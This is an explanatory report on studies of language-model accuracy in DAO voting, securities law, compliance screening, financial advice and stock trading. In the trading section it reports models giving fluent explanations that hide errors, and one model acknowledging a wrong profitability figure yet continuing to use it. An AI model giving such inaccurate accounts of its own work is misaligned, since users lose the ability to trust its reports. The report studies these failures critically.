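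If voters defer to a proposal's author, a lopsided result is weak evidence that members agree and weaker evidence that the proposal is good. Suppose the wallet grant passes with 97 per cent of the votes, partly because the developers are well known and voted early. A model that votes no because the team abandoned its last project would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the result, even if the team never delivers the wallet. Hall's comparison with a proxy adviser had a clearer target because the model was applying a written policy.

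### What happened to prices

Capponi and colleagues tried to measure more than agreement by checking what happened after each decision. They tracked the price of the DAO's token and total value locked, the value of what users have deposited in its programs, from three days before the decision to three days after. If the model chose better than the DAO, its choices should precede a rise more often.

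The price and total value locked rose about as often after the model's choices as after the DAO's. For two-option proposals that called for a change, the price rose after 45.9 per cent of the model's choices and 45.7 per cent of the DAO's. Across all four proposal types, weighted by number of proposals, the figures are about 47 per cent for the model and 46 per cent for the DAO. Total value locked rose after about 50 per cent of choices for both.

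Capponi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's decisions are "economically valid rather than random or purely mimetic". But the model and the DAO made the same choice more than 90% of the time, so the two sets of figures largely describe the same decisions. A model that copied every outcome would have matched the DAO's results exactly. The figures are also close to chance, so they offer little evidence that the DAO's own choices were good for the price.

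The model did worse than the DAO where they disagreed most. On the 71 proposals with several options and no change, the price rose after 32 per cent of the model's choices and 47 per cent of the DAO's. The paper's text gives a range of 46 to 52 per cent, which leaves out the model's 32 per cent. That result may be partly bad luck, because there were so few proposals.

The 250 or so proposals on which the model and the DAO disagreed are the useful ones for comparing them, but prices can't show which was right. If the DAO approved a grant that the model would have refused, nobody can observe how the price would have moved after a refusal. Three days is also too short to judge many decisions, such as a two-year grant, and the whole cryptocurrency market may move for unrelated reasons during that time. Capponi and colleagues propose that future studies compare DAOs that adopt such agents with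 similar ones that don't, which would better test whether a model leaves a DAO better off.

### Different advice for different voters

Agreement with the majority is an even worse measure of an adviser that serves one person. Chen, Hsu and Tsai (2025), in *Intelligent Decentralized Governance*, built such an adviser for KlimaDAO, which deals in carbon credits. Their model received the text of a proposal, four charts of the DAO's finances and the result of the previous vote. It reasoned step by step and made a recommendation suited to either a long-term holder or a short-term trader.

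In one example, a proposal would reduce the yield that KlimaDAO paid to holders. The model advised the long-term holder to support the cut because it would curb token inflation. It advised the trader to keep the higher yield, although this "risks depleting the treasury within six months". Each recommendation may serve the person who asked, but if traders hold most of a DAO's voting power, an adviser that serves each of them well could help them empty the treasury.

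Chen and colleagues report that the system agreed with the DAO on 63 of 65 past proposals (97 per cent). When its advice to holders differs from its advice to traders, at most one version can match the outcome of a two-option vote, and they don't explain which one they counted. They also don't report how many of the 65 proposals passed, so a program that always approves might have done as well. Such a system most needs to give holders and traders advice that suits them, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask any holders or traders whether it did.

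The same study shows that a model can reach the expected answer by faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues checked the model's explanations for wrong figures, misused terms and contradictions. They found at least one such error in 60 per cent of the explanations when the model did not reason step by step and in 32 per cent (21 of 65) when it did. The model disagreed with the DAO only twice, so if both counts refer to the same outputs, at least 19 of the 21 faulty explanations accompanied a recommendation that matched the DAO's decision. Most of the errors were small, such as 11.5 million instead of 11.25 million, but a voter who relies on the explanation to understand the proposal would still want to know about them.

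Chen and colleagues also project that clear explanations would raise turnout by 40 per cent. They assumed that 60 per cent of lapsed voters would return if they received a clear explanation, but did not show the explanations to any voters. The projected increase is always two-thirds of the assumed return rate, so assuming 50 per cent gives 33.3 per cent and assuming 70 per cent gives 46.7 per cent. Event Horizon's summaries did little to raise turnout, which is a reason to doubt even the lowest of these projections.

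### Newer models and newer proposals

GPT-4o-mini is more than two years old, so its results can't show how today's models would vote. The newest models with published results on past DAO votes seem to be GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which Jansen and Verdot tested on PowerDAO's 102 decisions. No one appears to have repeated the test with a model from 2026 yet.

In that test, GPT-5 rejected 46 proposals that the DAO had accepted and accepted only 3 that the DAO had rejected, a split far too lopsided to be due to chance. GPT-4-mini's disagreements were fairly even, at 14 and 20 respectively. Only a study of what became of those 46 projects could show whether GPT-5 was too strict or had noticed real weaknesses.

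The PowerDAO decisions run until 12 September 2025, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model can't have been trained on at least the last of them. Jansen and Verdot do not report results for the later decisions separately, and there would be too few to draw conclusions from.

A DAO could avoid the problems with the tally and the training data by having a current model record its choice on each new proposal before voting opens. But contested proposals are rare, and measuring a model's agreement on them to within 10 points either way takes about 100. At the rate in Capponi and colleagues' data, a DAO would need nearly 2,200 proposals to get that many. Balancer, the busiest of the eight DAOs, had less than half that number. DAOs could reach 100 sooner by pooling their records, but a model that votes well on lending limits may not vote well on grants.

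## How accurate models are in legal and compliance work

Some parts of legal work are easier to grade than a vote on a grant, because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and lawyers can often agree on which statute applies. But in the best-known early test on cryptocurrency law, models' answers were still graded against what other people had decided.

### GPT-3.5 on cryptocurrency cases

*Large Language Models in Cryptocurrency Securities Cases* (Trozze, Kleinberg and Davies, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 20 American lawsuits, eight of them investor class actions and the rest brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The model received only the factual allegations and had to name the federal civil laws and sections that the defendants had violated. The plaintiffs filed every case after the model's training data ended in June 2021, so it could not have memorised the charges.

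The researchers ran each case five times and compared the answers with the charges in the real complaint. They used two measures:

precision = correct charges named ÷ all charges named

recall = correct charges named ÷ all charges in the real complaint

On average, about two-thirds of the violations the model named were correct (precision 0.66), but it missed about three-quarters of the charges the lawyers brought (recall 0.25). In one SEC case with nine charges, it never found more than one of them. In five cases, it found none on any run.

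The lawyers' charges are an imperfect standard, because lawyers sometimes add weak charges to push a defendant towards a settlement. Judges also dismiss many securities class actions, so the model may have left out some charges that would have failed anyway. However, the researchers had to exclude many cases whose facts were too long for the model to read, so the test doesn't measure the model's accuracy on the longest cases.

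Trozze and colleagues see some promise in the pattern of errors, since a lawyer worried about malpractice would rather omit a good charge than bring a false one. A company checking its own conduct would be more concerned about omissions. If it asks which laws its token sale might break, a short list of correct answers could lead it to go ahead with a sale that breaks several laws missing from the list.

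ChatGPT did better at drafting. The researchers had it write complaints from news summaries of nine lawsuits, and cut the lawyers' complaints down to the same facts. Each of 88 mock jurors then read one complaint and decided whether its facts, if true, proved the charge. Of those who read a ChatGPT complaint, 80 per cent found the charge proven, compared with 88 per cent of those who read a lawyer's. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few jurors, the lawyers' true lead could be more than 20 points.

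The jurors were also poor judges of legal merit. A judge had dismissed four of the nine lawsuits, and in those four the jurors found the charge proven 31 times out of 36, slightly more often than in the lawsuits that went ahead. A complaint that convinces a layperson may therefore still be legally unsound, whoever wrote it.

### Four kinds of error

People usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, and some take much more work to find than others. Suppose a company asks a model for a memo on whether a token the company plans to sell is a security under the Howey test. The memo could go wrong in four ways.

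| Error | In the token memo | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | It cites a decision that doesn't exist | Searches for the case by name |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | It cites a real decision for a rule that the court rejected | Reads the decision |
| Missed rule | It leaves out a state law that also applies | Repeats the research |
| Wrong application to the facts | It concludes that buyers will profit by their own efforts, although the founders do all the work | Learns the facts and works through the test again |

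Invented sources are the only citation errors that are quick to check. In April 2026 Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations and wrote that a manual check would have exposed each of them instantly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that he did not count real cases whose holdings she had "completely mischaracterized", although he called such citations grossly misleading. False quotations from real cases take longer to check than invented sources but less time than mischaracterized holdings, because a reviewer has to open the decision but can then search it for the words.

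An argument that relied on an invented case is still unsupported after the case is deleted. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers removed the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A reviewer who checked only whether each cited case exists would have approved the revised filing.

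Some products sold to lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and then gives the model the documents it found to write from. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study that used more than 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. LexisNexis's tool answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's 42 per cent. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent. The three tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of questions.

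Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported what it said. A tool could therefore hallucinate even if, as LexisNexis promised, it linked only to real cases. In a trial question outside the main test, LexisNexis's tool relied on an abortion-law standard from a real Supreme Court decision that the court had overruled in 2022. Retrieval systems mostly look for similar text, but whether a case applies also depends on which court decided it and what has happened since.

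These rates describe products from 2024, so they can't show how often today's products go wrong. People still cite them as evidence about legal AI, for instance in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026).

### Newer tools against lawyers

*VLAIR*, by Vals AI, which evaluates AI systems, is a better guide to recent performance. It compares AI products with practising lawyers on legal research. Vals collected the answers in July 2025 and published the results that October. Its earlier report, published in February 2025, covered other tasks, such as summarising documents and building chronologies.

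Four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall on 200 questions from large American law firms, while lawyers from an American firm scored 69 per cent. The products were ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. The firms that supplied the questions also supplied reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 per cent and presentation for 10 per cent.

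On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80 per cent, the same as the average of the specialist products, but it scored six points lower than them on sources. This suggests that access to a legal database helps more with citing the law than with stating it correctly. The markers gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80 per cent does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The score is also not directly comparable with the 65 per cent that Magesh and colleagues reported, because the questions and the marking were different.

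Vals also reports figures that don't fit its overall scores. It says the AI products beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of the questions, by an average of 31 points. Where the lawyers won, their margin was 9 points. Together, those figures would put the AI products about 21 points ahead across all the questions, but the overall scores put them between 5 and 9 points ahead. The overall scores are safer to use.

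The lawyers scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which sometimes left out points that the model answer required. But they received fewer zeros than the AI products did, so an organisation that fears one disastrous answer more than many incomplete ones might prefer the lawyers' record. However, some of the products' failures were harmless because the product returned nothing or reported that it couldn't find the documents, so the user would know that someone still had to do the work.

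The products scored 14 points lower on average on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's score did not fall. A company selling a token across the United States faces this kind of question because state securities laws apply alongside federal law.

The products in the study may also be better than the market average. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. Vals discloses that at least one participant is also its customer. Vals made the task easier by telling the products which jurisdiction to search, but it allowed no follow-up questions, which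 a lawyer would normally ask.

The test is more than a year old, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Current products may well score higher, but only a new independent test would show by how much. Vendors have run newer tests. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one in which experienced lawyers reviewed the work of CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, on 50 complex tasks. Such tasks may resemble legal practice more closely than single questions do, but Thomson Reuters designed the benchmark, and Alexander is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability at the company.

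### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026, the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill.

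Vaquill counts 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Many entries record only a warning. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

The database can't show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Suppose 500 out of 100,000 AI-assisted filings contain an invented case one year, and 1,000 out of 400,000 do the next. The count doubles, but the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. The count also depends on how hard judges and opponents look. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it. The count could therefore have risen whether models became more accurate, became less accurate or stayed the same.

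The database shows that the problem has continued into 2026 and isn't limited to free chatbots. Most of the American entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, Vaquill found that about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

The database is also a poor guide to how often models make each type of error. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reported July totals of about 1,500 invented cases, 750 misrepresented cases and 500 false quotations. Invented cases may lead the list only because they are the easiest to catch. A missed rule will seldom appear, since an opponent who benefits from the omission has no reason to mention it.

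Models can invent evidence as well as law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a lawyer whose filing included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. Searching a legal database wouldn't reveal false testimony, so someone has to compare the filing with the trial record.

The errors have also appeared in legal decisions. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Formally, the model had only advised, since an arbitrator issued the award. But the losing side still received a binding decision based partly on invented law, and had to go to court to have it annulled.

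### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

A New York case shows how an error that takes minutes to find can decide a lawsuit. Flycatcher, a toy company, sued over trademarks in federal court, and in June 2025 the lawyer for one of the defendants filed a brief supporting a motion to dismiss. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge, Katherine Failla, later found that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist and that the brief attributed false quotations to other cases.

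The judge ordered the lawyer to explain why she should not sanction him. His response appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. She warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from checking his cases. While the matter was pending, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

At a hearing in August 2025, he admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but had never checked the citations himself. At two minutes per case, checking all 60 would have taken two hours.

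On 5 February 2026 Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, which lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. On 9 October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

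Failla wrote that she does not oppose the use of AI in legal research and writing. She punished the lawyer for repeatedly filing work he hadn't verified, and most lawyers who make one such mistake face much lighter penalties. His three rounds of AI review are the most instructive part of the case, because they were meant to catch errors and failed. A second check by a model adds little if the model doesn't look the cases up. A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake in 2026. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a clerk found false quotations in his draft, and that he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

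### Errors in compliance checks

Unlike court filings, most compliance decisions have no opponent looking for mistakes, and the errors that matter most are omissions. Suppose a bank screens a million transactions a month, of which 1,000 are suspicious. A model flags 90 per cent of the suspicious ones, missing 100, and also flags 1 per cent of the others. Staff receive 10,890 alerts, of which only 900 are correct, so precision is about 8 per cent.

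Even so, the model classifies 99 per cent of transactions correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 99.9 per cent correctly but miss every crime. An accuracy figure for a compliance model therefore means very little without its precision and recall.

The staff who review the alerts will find the false ones, but they never see the 100 suspicious transactions among the almost 990,000 that the model cleared. If the bank examined 1,000 cleared transactions at random, it would have only about a one in ten chance of finding even one miss. A long record without known misses is therefore weak evidence that the model misses few suspicious transactions. The bank could add test transactions that it knows to be suspicious and count how many the model flags, but this works only for types of crime that the bank already understands.

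Legal research scores don't measure any of this, because a law firm's question already implies that there is something to look for. The Santander experiment came closer, but it used invented cases and an old model. A bank would have to measure recall on its own transactions before letting a model clear them alone.

### Helping a lawyer and replacing one

The best evidence in favour of legal AI comes from studies of people working with it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early randomised trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues, tested newer tools. Upper-level law students completed six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work using a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, OpenAI's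 o1-preview reasoning model or no AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work.

The trial has since appeared in a journal. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38 to 140 per cent on five of the six tasks. Students using Vincent AI made up sources or facts at about the same rate as students without AI. Those using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also introduced new hallucinations. If most of these were invented cases, a careful lawyer might accept them in return for the deeper analysis, because removing invented cases is much easier than improving analysis. The same trade-off would be much worse for a system that files documents by itself.

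Both AI models in the trial are old, so the gains could be larger today. But the trial measured students working with a tool. They could reject a bad suggestion or look something up, so the results don't show what the tool would have produced alone. Vals did test the products alone, but on questions whose answers the law firms already knew.

A later trial involving Schwarcz suggests that the timing of AI help matters. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early in a piece of work did better in the later stages, even after they had lost access to it. This suggests that AI can help people understand a problem, not just do part of the work for them. The researchers also found risks in using AI to revise legal analysis.

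There is also some evidence for letting models decide. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, with variations in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the earlier experiment. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

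This counts in the model's favour for anyone who wants like cases treated alike. A bank's customers might also rather deal with a model that applies the policy than with a clerk who is kinder to some people. But the experiment used only one case, and it tested whether the model followed precedent, not whether the result was just. A model that ignores sympathy may still be inconsistent in other ways, as the reworded cases in the Santander experiment showed.

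A token is a security only if it meets all four conditions of the Howey test. If a model judges each condition correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only 81 per cent of the time. A lawyer can use a model's token memo to find the relevant cases quickly, and then use their own judgement on the condition where the company's plan is weakest.

Even with a perfect memo, the company would have to decide whether to change the token, register it, sell it only abroad or accept some risk of a lawsuit. The choice depends on how much its owners are prepared to lose. Trozze and colleagues had the same difficulty with their scoring, since lawyers may leave out a valid charge for strategic reasons. A model can set out the options, but someone must have the authority to choose between them and take responsibility for the result.

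The difference matters more when the model has tools. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* warns that an agent able to send email or file court documents could disclose privileged material to the wrong party or miss a deadline. The disclosure can't be undone, and a missed deadline can end a claim. Garfield.Law's ban on proposing case law prevents one kind of error, but a small business could still lose a good claim because the system left out a fact or applied a rule wrongly.

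## How reliable models are in financial advice, credit and trading

People can check a financial prediction against what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid or a share rose, without relying on a lawyer's or a DAO's decision. But chance affects every loan and trade, so it can take years of results to tell whether a model is good or just lucky. Personal advice is harder to check because two competent advisers may recommend different portfolios to the same client.

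### Advice that suits the client

Suitability rules for financial advice require a recommendation to reflect a client's age, income, investment horizon, need for cash and willingness to take risks. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models take all of these into account. They invented 1,000 clients, varying each characteristic almost independently of the others. They then asked GPT-4o and three sizes of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

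Ross and Lo trained a simple statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's details and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction. They did not judge whether any portfolio was right or wrong. The table shows how much of the predictive weight came from the client's own description of their risk tolerance.

| Model | Shares, no web search | Shares, web search | Bonds, no web search | Bonds, web search |
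|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse", meaning that the model reduces a decision with many factors to one or two. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The newer models also give risk tolerance the most weight for shares and bonds, but they give other factors much more weight than GPT-4o does.

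Heavy reliance on risk tolerance isn't necessarily a mistake. In a standard textbook model of investing, the share of wealth to put into risky assets is

(μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ − r is the expected return above a safe investment, σ is the volatility of the risky assets and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. With an extra return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, an investor whose γ is 2.5 should hold half their wealth in risky assets, and one whose γ is 5 should hold a quarter. Age and income do not appear in the formula. An earlier study of 32 models by Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate.

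Ross and Lo reply that a client's willingness to take risks differs from their capacity to do so. A 30-year-old with a secure job and a 64-year-old who will need the money in two years may both call themselves aggressive investors, but a fall in share prices would do much more harm to the older client. People also tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising. The reply is a good one because the textbook formula leaves out how soon the client will need the money.

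The measure can also count good advice as a failure. Whether the client was saving for education accounted for 84 per cent of the weight in GPT-4o's allocations to tax-advantaged accounts. One of the 20 products was a college savings plan, so a careful human adviser might have done the same. Ross and Lo did not give the profiles to human advisers, so the study can't show whether people would have used more of the information.

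All four models spread money more widely when they had to search the web first, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios, which could increase the risk of correlated errors. When Ross and Lo made search available or encouraged it without requiring it, the model used it for fewer than 1 per cent of clients.

### Following the advice for a lifetime

Generic advice can still be better than what a person does now. To measure this, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing, and had prompts from 952 people after checks. They then simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22, with random pay rises, job losses and market returns, and had each simulated person follow GPT-5.2's advice every year.

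One simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The software takes a prompt from a real respondent in similar circumstances, who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and substitutes the simulated person's figures. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund, automatic investment of perhaps 15 to 25 per cent of gross pay, and a separate account for fun. A second model converts this advice into amounts of $44,378 for spending, $12,445 for diversified share funds and $5,400 for bonds. The simulation then draws the next year's events and repeats the process.

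Following the advice would move most people closer to what economists recommend. A third of respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone owned shares, mainly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 by age 30. Choukhmane and colleagues found similar patterns with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

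The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Simulated people who had followed the advice since they were 22 held up to 40 percentage points more of their wealth in shares than real people of the same age. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied one round of advice to each respondent's actual finances, the average proportion of wealth held in shares rose by only about 5 percentage points. The 5-point figure is a better guide to what someone could expect in the first year, though it also assumes that they follow all the model's advice.

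The advice was weaker on details. To reproduce it in a standard economic model, the researchers had to assume that people value spending next year 3.4 per cent more than spending this year. At that rate, a dollar's worth of spending in 30 years counts about 2.7 times as much as it does today. People who followed the advice would save too much and spend too little in retirement. More than 98 per cent of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 per cent of savings, a popular rule of thumb.

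More seriously, when people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 told them to cut spending by a similar percentage, even if they had enough savings to cover the gap. That defeats much of the purpose of the emergency fund the model had told them to build. It also rarely told people to rebalance after share prices had moved. A detailed prompt written by the researchers improved the advice on job loss and retirement but not on rebalancing.

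The same question could also produce different answers. When the researchers sent each prompt five times, the standard deviation for the median person was 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share of wealth in equities and $3,220 for recommended annual spending. Most of this variation came from the advice itself, not from the second model's translation of it into numbers.

Advice also depended on who wrote the prompt. Prompts by women led to 4.1 per cent less wealth at 60 than prompts by men, mainly because the model recommended fewer shares. Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In any one year, the recommended share of diversified equity funds was 1.5 percentage points lower for prompts written by women and labelled female than for prompts written by men and labelled male. About two-thirds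 of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label alone. Holding fewer shares also means losing less in a crash, so women were not simply worse off, but the label gave the model no good reason to treat them differently.

These results fit with those of Ross and Lo, although only one of the two papers sounds optimistic. A simple rule such as "build an emergency fund and buy a diversified share fund" helps someone who keeps all their savings in cash, but it is much less useful to someone who has just lost their job or is about to retire. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of income when prompts mentioned financial hardship, so it can respond to circumstances that a person thinks to mention.

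### Four kinds of mistake about shares

In trading, a model has to predict what other investors are also trying to predict. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested how well models do this, working at Spain's securities regulator. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. They then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

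The models' reasoning failed in four ways. The first was using bad data, as when a model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German firm, for the Spanish company Amadeus IT. Models also misinterpreted financial measures, for example by treating a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign instead of a possible bargain. Some made arithmetic errors, including a weighted score of 0.71 that should have been 0.56. Finally, models checked and explained their own work poorly. One stated that it had used the wrong figure for a company's profitability but kept using it, and another gave every bank the same score of 0.85.

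Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk did not publish how often each of these errors occurred. They report that later versions made fewer of them, but all four kinds still occurred in January 2026. Fluent explanations often hid the mistakes, making them worse for the casual investors most likely to rely on those explanations.

The researchers asked the models for scores in three ways. With the simple prompt, they didn't say how to calculate the scores. With the structured prompt, they specified six categories, such as valuation and growth, and the measures and weights for each. In the third version, a person checked the structured answer and had the model correct errors. The results below are averages across the four models. The information ratio is the average monthly return above the index divided by the standard deviation of that return, so a higher figure means steadier gains.

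| Method | Monthly return above the index | Information ratio | Shares called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.35% | 0.06 | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 0.58 | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt, then human correction | 3.04% | 0.68 | 57.1% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that models can beat the market, but not reliably without supervision. Only Gemini and Perplexity had statistically significant returns with structured prompts alone. ChatGPT's monthly share of correct calls ranged from 34 to 71 per cent.

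The returns are weaker evidence for human correction than they appear. Correction added 0.8 percentage points a month to returns but slightly reduced the proportion of correct calls. The information ratios imply a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 points for each average return, so chance could easily account for the difference, although the portfolios overlapped, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than those figures suggest. Reviewers also sometimes continued making corrections after the month had begun. They were supposed to use only earlier information, but they could have seen which shares were already rising.

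The errors are a better argument for review. Someone who notices that a model has used the wrong company's accounts should correct the mistake, even if the resulting trade would have made money. Official company filings could help correct bad data, but adding them had a mixed effect on returns. The monthly return rose from 0.35 to about 1 per cent with the simple prompt, but fell from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent with structured prompts. The fall was partly because DeepSeek often failed to read long documents.

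### How long skill takes to show

An information ratio can be used to estimate how long a record must be. Over n months, the standard error of the average return is the monthly standard deviation divided by √n. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the record has to last about

n = (2 / IR)² months

where IR is the monthly information ratio. At the structured prompt's ratio of 0.58, this takes about 12 months, slightly longer than the test. At the simple prompt's 0.06, it takes more than 90 years. A monthly ratio of 0.2 would still be good for a fund, and it would take 100 months to demonstrate.

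Ten months is therefore a short record, even for an impressive result. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also tested 12 combinations of model and method, and when people try many strategies, the best one usually looks better than it is. They advise caution because the period was short and the companies kept updating their models during the test.

Contests that last a few weeks are much less informative. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, which gives models real money and lets them trade without human approval. In its first season, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489 on 3 November 2025, while the other four lost between 42 and 59 per cent. Together the six lost about 30 per cent.

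A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders who bought and sold the same assets at random and found that about 10 per cent of them did as well as the leader at that point. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of six such traders would do so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. Luck could therefore explain the leader's returns, which makes them a weak basis for choosing a model to trade.

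Season 1.5, which ended in December 2025, appears to be the most recent season with published results. Eight models traded American technology shares for two weeks in four contests with different rules. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of their capital overall. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that the winner, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and gained 12 per cent on average.

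Grok accounted for four of the six profits, and the other seven models for two. If the 32 results were independent, the chance that any one model would profit in all four contests would be only about 1 per cent. But the contests ran during the same two weeks on similar shares, so a model that happened to favour the right companies could profit in all of them, and four profits may be little better evidence than one. Over two weeks, a model would need a monthly information ratio of about 2.8 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, nearly five times the ratio for the structured prompts in Spain.

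Large losses across many models are more informative than one model's win, especially when the models trade too often. But the contests may understate what a complete trading system could do. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season as a test of models with "minimal guidance". Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, says models need sophisticated software and data around them to have a chance.

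A blog called Flat Circle followed 11 market contests between AI models, according to Business Standard. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. A company advertising an AI trader could therefore truthfully cite a profitable model from any of the contests.

Models may do better at narrower tasks. Sing Tao Headline's *AI炒股蝕多賺少？* (2026) reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of changes in earnings expectations 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. It gives no baseline, and if most expectations rose that quarter, a program that always predicted a rise might have done as well. An accurate earnings forecast also doesn't guarantee a profitable trade, because the share price may already reflect it.

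### Backtests and what the model remembers

Live tests are slow, so developers often use a backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices. This works for a fixed rule, such as buying last month's best performers, if its designer didn't choose it with hindsight. But a language model's training data may include what happened next. For example, a current model asked to choose investments as though it were February 2020 has already been trained on text about the pandemic.

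*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes a test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with an error of less than 1 per cent for dates covered by its training data. Its errors were much larger for later dates. The paper also cites a study by Li and colleagues in which most published trading agents failed to beat simple baselines once the test used dates after the model's training data ended.

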